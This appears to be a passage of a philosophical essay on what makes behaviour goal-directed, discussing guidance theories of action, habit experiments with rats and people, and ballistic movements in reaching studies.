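A miss is a failure for the man throwing paper at the basket, even if he would not get up to correct it, whereas undamaged shoes would not be a failure for the marathon runner at all. It is therefore better to ask whether the action would have failed by the agent's own standards than whether the agent would have responded to the failure. A plan in Shepherd's sense can be a single step, so a plan to throw the paper into the basket need not include what to do if it misses.

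But this change also makes the test less useful. We can often see whether someone tries again, but we can't know that a miss is a failure by the man's own standards unless we already know what he was aiming at. His behaviour before he throws, such as looking at the basket and turning towards it, is better evidence of his aim than what he does afterwards.

People also adjust to preserve things that are not their goals. Suppose a woman is reading by candlelight near an open window. Whenever a draught makes the flame flicker, she shields it with her hand. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses Bratman's ideas to argue that people intend the outcomes they chose their plan to bring about. The woman shields the flame to keep it burning, but she did not choose to read for that reason.

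Her adjustments show that the flame matters to her while she reads. To find out what the reading is for, we need to know which of the two she would give up for the other. At dawn she would let the candle go out and keep reading, but if she lost interest in the book, she would not stay up to tend the candle.

### Caring about failure and being able to repair it

An agent may fail to respond because it cannot detect the failure, cannot do anything about it, or does not care. If having a goal required an actual readiness to adjust, none of these agents would have the goal. The bomber cases support excluding only the agent that does not care. Strategic Bomber could follow the children if he wanted to, whereas Terror Bomber above the clouds would follow them if he knew where they had gone.

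So the test is about whether the agent cares about the outcome, and her ability to repair a failure matters only because it lets her show that she cares. A fairer test is whether she would adjust if she knew about the failure and could fix it with almost no effort. If the ball of paper landed on the rim of the basket, within reach, the man in the armchair would probably give it a push. If he would not do even that, he may have been throwing it just for fun. The runner would not even press a button to wear down his shoes.

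The fairer version is reasonably clear for people, because we can imagine giving someone better information or longer arms without changing what she wants. It is much less clear for a simple machine. Suppose we gave the blue-minimizing robot a device that could tell holograms from solid objects. We would still have to decide how the robot used that information, because its present program doesn't settle this. It might ignore holograms, look for the projector, or go on shooting as before. The robot has no aim that we could hold fixed while improving its abilities. That is a good reason to doubt that it pursues the destruction of blue things. It is a better reason than the robot's failure to correct, because Terror Bomber above the clouds also fails to correct.

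### Food that has lost its value

Experimenters can change how much an animal wants an outcome and see whether it behaves differently. The standard method comes from psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, typically by letting the rats eat many of them. Another method is to give the rats a drug that makes them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats go back to the lever, which now produces no food.

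It is important that no pellets come. If they did, a rat might press less because it had discovered at the lever that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. Without pellets, the rat can't learn this at the lever. So if it presses less than a rat that still wants the pellets, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

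Behaviour therefore has to meet two criteria to be goal-directed in Dickinson's narrow sense. First, the animal has to know that its action produces the outcome. A rat that had merely acquired a tendency to press the lever whenever it saw it would not meet this criterion. Second, the animal has to be able to judge the outcome by its present needs and use that judgment in deciding whether to act. A rat that knew that pressing produced pellets would fail this criterion if losing interest in the pellets did not affect its pressing.

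The experiment also separates the loss of an outcome's value from its failure to occur. In the final stage, pressing produces no food for any of the rats, and they differ only in whether they would still want it.

After a moderate amount of training, rats press less for pellets that have lost their value, so they meet both criteria. After extensive training, they keep pressing. Psychologists call this a habit and infer that the sight of the lever, or of the box around it, now triggers the pressing. According to de Wit and colleagues, the usual explanation is that two systems control behaviour, one for goals and one for habits, and that repetition shifts control towards the habit system. Studies of rats with damage to different brain areas support the idea that the two systems are separate.

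The heavily trained rat is a difficult case for Dretske's view that learning gives behaviour its goal. The rat learned to press the lever because pressing brought food, so on his view the pressing should still be directed at food, even after the rat has stopped wanting it. Perhaps it is, in the way the goose's pull is directed at an egg that is no longer there. But it would be strange to say that the rat is pressing in order to get food it doesn't want.

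### Habits in people

When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to an outcome's value, even though people seem to have many habits of this kind. In that experiment, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate their fill of one of the snacks. When tested, the people who had trained for three days were more inclined to keep pressing for the snack they were full of. General fullness or tiredness would not explain the result, since there was a second snack for comparison.

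Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extended training, and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students at Cambridge learned to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists by pressing pedals. A white shape on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, and the student had 750 milliseconds to press the left pedal. One group had two practice trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that it would receive no more shocks.

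A student who acted only to avoid shocks would stop pressing the pedal for that wrist and keep pressing the other. The longer training did not make students more likely to press the useless pedal. Longer training also made no difference in a version with loud noises instead of shocks, or in a task where people worked for rewards. Two attempts to replicate Tricomi and colleagues' experiment failed as well.

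The number of participants does not seem to be the explanation. De Wit and colleagues had at least 24 people in each group, and 16 in total would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues found. This comparison is only rough because, as de Wit and colleagues warn, three of their experiments used very different tasks. The short training may also matter. The longer version of the shock task had 99 trials about 9 seconds apart, or around 15 minutes of practice, while an everyday habit usually has years of practice behind it.

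The results would have been hard to interpret even if more students had kept pressing. Someone might press the useless pedal because she isn't quite sure the electrodes are off, and she would then still be trying to avoid a shock. So the experimenters asked the students afterwards how confident they had been that no shock would follow. De Wit and colleagues also point out that a person may keep responding because her habits are strong or because her control over her behaviour is weak, and that this kind of test doesn't show which. The same ambiguity affects claims about conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients more often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value.

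*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports a later experiment, using a game-like phone app, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to an outcome's value. But people who were more engaged with the app were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more training and won more rewards. So the number of repetitions can't be all that matters. Perhaps people who keep thinking about what they are doing don't come to do it out of habit.

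Other experiments have tried to stop people from responding out of habit. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes one by Verhoeven and colleagues, in which some participants resolved not to press for a particular outcome, while others made a plan of the form "if I see this picture, I will press that key". The if-then plans prevented mistakes better, at least when the outcomes were abstract images. We should expect this if a habit connects a situation with a response and leaves out the outcome, because only the if-then plan mentions the situation. Webb and colleagues used if-then plans to disrupt a response that people had practised in the laboratory for five days, but the plans did not break participants' smoking habits.

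The people who slipped had resolved not to press for an outcome and were able to hold back, but they sometimes pressed anyway and produced the outcome they were trying to avoid.

### Wanting the outcome and correcting the movement

The lever experiments measure how often a rat presses, however its paw reaches the lever. When heavily trained rats keep pressing after the food has lost its value, that value no longer affects whether they press. But they may still correct their movements, and a rat whose paw slipped off the lever might well put it back.

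People can keep correcting a movement after its outcome has lost its value, as in an everyday slip. During a power cut, a woman walks into her kitchen and reaches for the light switch, although she knows the power is off. If her finger lands beside the switch, she feels her way across to it. She corrects her reach as well as she would with the power on, but the fact that pressing the switch is useless hasn't stopped her from reaching for it.

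By contrast, the woman who releases her model boat would adjust. If her friend at the landing stage rang to say he was going home and could not collect the boat, she would not launch it. Until she lets go, her behaviour depends on what the outcome is worth to her, although she cannot correct the boat's course afterwards.

| Behaviour | Would it have happened if the outcome had lost its value beforehand? | Does anything correct it on the way? |
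|---|---|---|
| Steering a model boat to the stage | No | Yes |
| Releasing a model boat towards the stage | No | No |
| Reaching for a light switch out of habit | Yes | Yes |
| Sneezing | Yes | No |

If we had to choose one of these properties as the mark of acting for a goal, sensitivity to value would be the better choice. The woman with the boat acts in order to get it to the stage. The woman in the kitchen knows that there won't be any light, so she is not pressing the switch in order to have light, however skillfully her finger finds it.

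But applying the test to every movement would be too strict. On an ordinary evening, the same habit takes the woman's hand to the switch, and it would have done so even if the power had been off. Most people would still say that she pressed the switch to get some light. This is plausible because of how she would respond if the room stayed dark. She would try the switch again, check the bulb or look for a torch, because she had wanted the light and expected it to come on, whereas in the power cut she just feels a little foolish.

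## Movements that cannot be corrected once they have begun

A frog cannot redirect its tongue after shooting it at a fly. A dart player cannot steer a dart after throwing it, and a man who has posted a card to his sister plays no further part in delivering it. Yet the frog seems to shoot its tongue to catch the fly, the player throws the dart to hit the board, and the man posts the card so that his sister will read it. If all three are acting for a goal, then acting for a goal does not require guidance.

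Only one of these examples is a real threat to Frankfurt's theory that people act only while they guide their movements. The man can guide his hand until the card drops into the postbox, and if someone jogs his elbow he can try the slot again. He can't correct what happens after that, when his part is over. If postal workers reroute a card that went to the wrong town, they make the correction, not him. The dart's flight also happens after the player's own movement. Frankfurt can say that these people guide their hands and that their aims determine what the movements are for.

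The frog is different because the strike is its own movement. If the strike is ballistic, meaning that the frog can't alter it after launching it, Frankfurt can't appeal to the frog's guidance of the movement. The snake's strike, which the 1943 paper classes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, raises the same problem. The more human movements are ballistic, the more serious the problem is for a theory of human action, and physiologists have tested whether human movements are ballistic.

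### Moving the target during a reach

Signals take time to travel from the eyes and hand to the brain and back. Desmurget and Grafton explain in *Forward modeling allows feedback control for fast reaching movements* that these delays led to the proposal that the brain plans a reach mostly in advance, with sensory feedback affecting only the very end.

In 1986, Denis Pélisson, Melvyn Goodale, Claude Prablanc and colleagues tested whether people could correct a reach without noticing that anything had changed. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. A target appears off to one side, and the participant must look at and point to it as quickly and accurately as she can. Her eyes jump towards it after about 200 milliseconds (ms), and her hand starts moving 50 to 100 ms later. On some trials, the experimenters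 move the target slightly nearer or farther away while her eyes are jumping.

She doesn't see this happen, because the brain partly suppresses vision during such a jump. The eyes normally land about 10% short of a target anyway, so she can't tell from a small error when they land that anything has moved. The apparatus also hides her hand as soon as it starts moving, so she can't correct the movement by comparing her hand's position with the target's.

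None of the participants reported that the target had moved, but their hands shifted by the same distance as the target. The corrected reaches took about as long as the others, and the hand sped up and slowed down once, without the second burst of speed typical of a deliberate change of course.

The target moved before the hand did, so the brain could have planned the reach for the new position. But the shoulder muscles become active at almost the same time as the eyes start to move, which suggests that the first command had already been sent. Komilis and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by moving the target after the hand had set off. Their participants could see the target move, but they corrected their reaches just as smoothly. The table gives results that Gaveau and colleagues report from several experiments.

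| Typical length of reach | When the target moved | What the hand did |
|---|---|---|
| 420 ms | During the eye movement | Corrected about 90% of the error |
| 450 ms | As the hand set off | Corrected 88–100% |
| 450 ms | When the hand was moving fastest, about 185 ms into the reach | Corrected 20–40% |
| 300 ms | During the eye movement | Made fast corrections |
| 210 ms | During the eye movement | Made no corrections |

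Saunders and Knill (2003) instead changed what people saw of their own hands. A virtual ball marked the position of the fingertip, and as the reach began, the experimenters moved the ball 2 centimetres to one side. The hand started to compensate after about 160 ms, although the participants hadn't noticed the change. Gaveau and colleagues warn that the ball moved often enough for people to have learned to expect the shift.

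A reach at ordinary speed is therefore not ballistic, but a reach that takes about 200 ms or less may well be. Even a slower reach cannot be corrected for errors that arise near its end. The fastest responses to a moved target in these experiments take about 125 ms, so in a reach of 450 ms, anything that goes wrong in the last 125 ms, more than a quarter of the movement, happens too late to correct. The hand may still be correcting earlier errors during that time. These figures are for human arms, and a frog's strike would have to be tested separately.

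### Moving a limb without feeling it

*Conscious and Unconscious Control of Spatial Action* (Hommel, 2017) reports that people who have lost all feeling in a limb can still carry out goal-directed actions with it, which seems at first to be good evidence for ballistic action. Monkeys can also still grasp, walk and jump after experimenters remove feeling from their limbs. Such findings supported the idea of a "motor program", a stored set of commands that can run from start to finish without feedback.

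But the same findings may show that the brain has another way of keeping track of the limb. Greenwald (1970), in *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control*, describes experiments by Edward Taub and A. J. Berman on monkeys that had no feeling in either forelimb. The monkeys could use these limbs for various purposes even when blindfolded. Taub and Berman could not find any sense guiding the movements, and suggested that the brain was monitoring its own outgoing commands.

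Moved-target experiments provide some support for this suggestion. Bard and colleagues (1999) tested a patient who had lost all feeling through nerve damage but could still move normally. She couldn't see her hand during the reach, but when the target moved, she still made fast corrections in reaches of about 300 ms. Sabes, in *The planning and control of reaching movements*, says that patients like her are as accurate as other people at this task when neither group can see their hands.

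The usual explanation is that the brain uses a "forward model" to predict the results of its commands. It keeps a copy of each command it sends to the arm, works out from the copy where the hand should be by now, and compares this with the latest information about the target. If they don't match, it adjusts the next command. Prediction helps because information from the senses is always slightly out of date. If a hand moves 30 centimetres in 400 ms, and signals from the arm take 100 ms to arrive and have an effect, the hand will have moved another 7.5 centimetres, on average, by the time they do.

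The patient's corrections do not prove that her brain predicted her hand's position. Gaveau and colleagues allow that it might instead have adjusted its commands directly when the target moved. A prediction is also only as accurate as the model that produces it. If a machine pushes someone's arm in an unfamiliar way, they can no longer make smooth corrections, even with accurate feedback. Similarly, it is hard to see how the patient could correct for a nudge to her hidden arm, because she could not sense it or infer it from her own commands.

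### Corrections against the person's will

These experiments help Frankfurt by showing that far fewer human movements are ballistic than people had thought. But he requires the agent to guide her movements, and she may not be the one making the fast corrections.

Pisella and colleagues (2000) asked people to point at a green target that jumped to one side on a fifth of the trials, just as the hand started moving. They told one group to follow the target if it jumped and the other group to stop moving immediately. In the second group, people's hands still followed the target to its new position on 9% of the trials in which it jumped, and they were very frustrated when this happened.

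The timing suggests that the participants weren't just being careless. In both groups, corrections first appeared in reaches lasting about 200 ms, and the instructions made no difference in reaches shorter than 240 ms. The unwanted corrections disappeared in reaches longer than about 300 ms, when people had enough time to stop. In a preliminary test, a patient with damage to the frontal lobe followed the target every time, although she could repeat the instruction to stop.

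So for a short period, the process that corrects the hand does not respond to the person's decision to stop. It would be strange to say that she is guiding her hand to the place she is trying to keep it from reaching. One could reply that she started the reach, and that the corrections normally serve her aim in reaching. The group that had to follow the target presumably welcomed them. Kelley's view of unconscious motor representations suggests that a correction is the agent's own whenever it serves one of her aims. If so, the people following the target guided their hands in the 200 to 240 ms range, while the people trying to stop did not. But the corrections were the same in both groups, so on this view it is the agent's aim that makes them hers.

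Pisella and colleagues also tested I.G., a 29-year-old woman with damage to both sides of the posterior parietal cortex. She could point accurately at a still target, though less consistently than other people, and she could stop her hand as quickly as they could. But when the target jumped, she made almost none of the fast corrections, and most of her corrections added a lot of time to the reach. She said she had to work out which way the target had jumped before she could change direction.

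When the target stayed still, a quick reach by I.G. could look the same as a healthy person's and succeed equally well. If the target had jumped, only the healthy person's hand would have followed it. It is hard to believe that this difference means only the healthy person was reaching in order to touch the target.

The healthy participants raise a similar problem. Their reaches took about 100 to 450 ms, and the fastest showed no sign of correction. The same person, following the same instructions, might take 150 ms on one trial and 350 ms on the next. On a strict version of the guidance theory, only the second reach would count as an action. But she meant to do the same thing both times, and probably wouldn't have noticed any difference except in speed.

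### Stout on ballistic action

In *Actions and Achievements*, Rowland Stout defines a ballistic action as one in which the agent controls the start of a process that has the intended result, but does not control it afterwards. The definition covers posting a card and throwing a dart as well as ballistic movements of the body. Stout thinks people do perform ballistic actions, but that philosophers are wrong to treat them as typical.

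Stout argues that there is no moment at which the agent is doing such an action, even though she does it. Suppose the man posts his card on Monday and it reaches his sister on Thursday. He has then got a card to her, but it is hard to say when he was getting it to her. On Monday he was only putting it in the postbox, and on Wednesday he was at work thinking about something else. If he had carried the card to her house, he would have been taking it to her the whole way.

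In a fully controlled action like carrying the card, the agent exercises a power to achieve the result. In a ballistic action, according to Stout, he exercises only a power to do something likely to lead to it. Stout concludes that fully controlled action is more fundamental. The card example makes this view attractive, because the man got the card to his sister by putting it in the box, which he did control.

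The man could truthfully have said "I'm sending my sister a card" as he stood at the postbox. But that doesn't describe the successful delivery Stout has in mind, because it would have been just as true if the card had later been lost.

Deliberate blinks are harder for Stout to explain. A woman who blinks to signal to a friend can't control the blink once it has started, and she doesn't produce it by making any other bodily movement. So if the blink is ballistic, there seems to be no fully controlled action by which she performs it. She may control her decision to blink, but it would be odd to regard that decision as a more fundamental example of action than the blink itself.

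Stout agrees that people perform ballistic actions, so guidance is not necessary for every action, even if he is right that controlled action is more fundamental. But if ballistic actions make sense only against a background of controlled ones, a creature that could perform only ballistic actions might not be acting at all. This would not be a reason to deny that a frog acts when it strikes, because frogs also turn and hop.

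### The carbon copier

Stout uses this distinction to defend Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe it. *Ballistic Action* (2018) describes one problem case, painting a wall yellow, in which the painter seems to have to look at the wall to know what colour it is turning.

Davidson's carbon copier example is meant to be a clear counterexample to the view that people must know they are doing something in order to do it intentionally. A man presses hard as he writes but isn't confident that all ten copies are coming out legible. Davidson thinks that if the man is producing ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

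Stout replies that the example fails because, if making ten copies is a ballistic action, the copier is never in the process of making them, and so is never making them without knowing it. He is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and he presumably knows that.

Others reply that his success is too lucky to be intentional. Michael Thompson compares making the copies to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares the man making them to a slow, untrained person trying to run a four-minute mile. Shepherd and Carter (2022) answer this objection in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* with the case of a highly skilled agent.

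Shepherd and Carter use the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 his batting average was .359, so he got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat, while the average player did in 26%. Suppose he intends to get a hit, believes he is getting one, and succeeds through an excellent swing. They think he gets the hit intentionally, because his success comes from his control. But he doesn't know he is getting a hit, because he could easily have failed. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

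This is a strong answer to Thompson and Small, but it doesn't answer Stout. A ball thrown at 90 miles an hour covers the 60.5 feet from the pitcher's mound in about 0.46 seconds if it doesn't slow down. The batter has to judge the pitch and swing in that time, so he probably can't correct much of the swing. After the ball leaves his bat, the result depends partly on the fielders. Stout could say that Pujols got a hit but that there was no moment when he was getting one.

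Some of Shepherd and Carter's everyday examples are better suited to answering Stout. Rick tries to shave over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood, and sometimes succeeds. He can adjust the razor all the way across, so if he doesn't cut himself, it is natural to say that he was shaving the patch cleanly. But halfway across, he didn't know he would succeed. Stout would have to say that Rick knew only that he was shaving carefully. This reply is less plausible for Rick than for the copier because Rick is in control throughout.

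### Kicking with a remote control

Kelley (2022) argues in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* that a movement the agent cannot correct can still be an action, even if it is slow. Ananya has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke and moves it with a remote control. She can choose the speed, direction and path of a kick, but she can't adjust it after pressing the buttons. Jonny kicks in the usual way, and Kelley asks what could make his kick intentional and hers not.

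The obvious answer is that Jonny has "concurrent control", which Kelley defines, following Frankfurt, as being in a position to intervene effectively while the movement is under way. She replies that people often act without it. A quick blink, a snap of the fingers and a flick at a crumb are very hard to stop once they have begun. In another case, a runner sprints for the finishing line and her limbs freeze exactly as she crosses it. Her momentum carries her over, and she still seems to have crossed the line intentionally.

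Kelley concludes that people can control a movement through what they do beforehand, which she calls "future-oriented control". If this is enough for a quick movement, she sees no reason why it shouldn't be enough for a slow one. So, on her view, Ananya kicks intentionally. For similar reasons, Kelley thinks that a person can intentionally sneeze by looking up at the sun, or laugh by thinking of a joke.

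Not everyone will accept these last examples. Kelley quotes Kieran Setiya, who says he could make himself blush by dropping his trousers in public but would not be blushing intentionally. The dispute about goals, however, doesn't depend on whether the sneeze is an action. The person looks at the sun in order to sneeze, and she can guide her head and eyes as she does so. The sneeze may simply be the outcome she is acting for. Similarly, Ananya presses the buttons in order to kick, and she guides her finger as she presses them. The blink is a better counterexample to Frankfurt because it doesn't follow from another movement that the agent guides.

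Kelley also imagines pressing a button that sets off a distant bomb. Her finger goes into a spasm as soon as it starts to move, so she can't adjust it, but it still presses the button as she planned. She thinks she still sets off the bomb intentionally. This example is less convincing than the blink because, if the spasm pushes the button down, her success looks more like that of the nervous climber, whose hands also do what he intended without his intention directing them.

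### Where else guidance might be found

A guidance theorist could limit the action to the part that the agent guides. This works well for the dart and the card, but it has strange results within a single movement. If errors in the last eighth of a second of a reach cannot be corrected in time, a person reaching for a cup would apparently stop acting just before she touched it.

To avoid this, the theorist could say that a whole reach is guided as long as the agent guides enough of it. The frog's strike might then be part of a longer action that begins when the frog turns towards the fly, if it can correct the turn. Kelley considers a similar proposal and points out that we could also treat Ananya's button press and kick as a single movement and say that she guides the first part. If guiding one part is enough, the theory no longer gives us a reason to exclude her kick.

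We could also count aiming before launch as guidance. The dart player can correct her stance and grip until she throws, and Ananya can change the settings on her remote until she presses the button. This is a real form of control, and requiring it would exclude an agent that launches its behaviour without regard to where the target is. But if aiming beforehand is enough, Frankfurt can no longer object to causal theories just because they explain action by what happened before the movement.

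Neither proposal explains the woman who blinks to signal to her friend. She has no target to aim at, and no part of the blink is slow enough to guide, so she controls only whether and when it happens.

She might blink again if her friend didn't notice, so a guidance theorist could count this readiness to try again as guidance. A frog that shot at the fly again after missing would then count as guided too. But Frankfurt's guidance has to be present during the movement, and a second blink can't correct the first. Some agents also get only one attempt. A honeybee that stings a person usually leaves its sting behind and dies, and a dart player may be throwing the last dart of the match. If acting for a goal required being ready to try again, the last throw would be the only one that wasn't aimed at winning, which would be odd.

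The theorist could answer that the player would throw again if the rules allowed it, and that the woman would have corrected her blink if she had been fast enough. This is probably true, but Frankfurt requires an agent to be both prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. The answer would keep only the first requirement, which the driver with the broken cable also meets.
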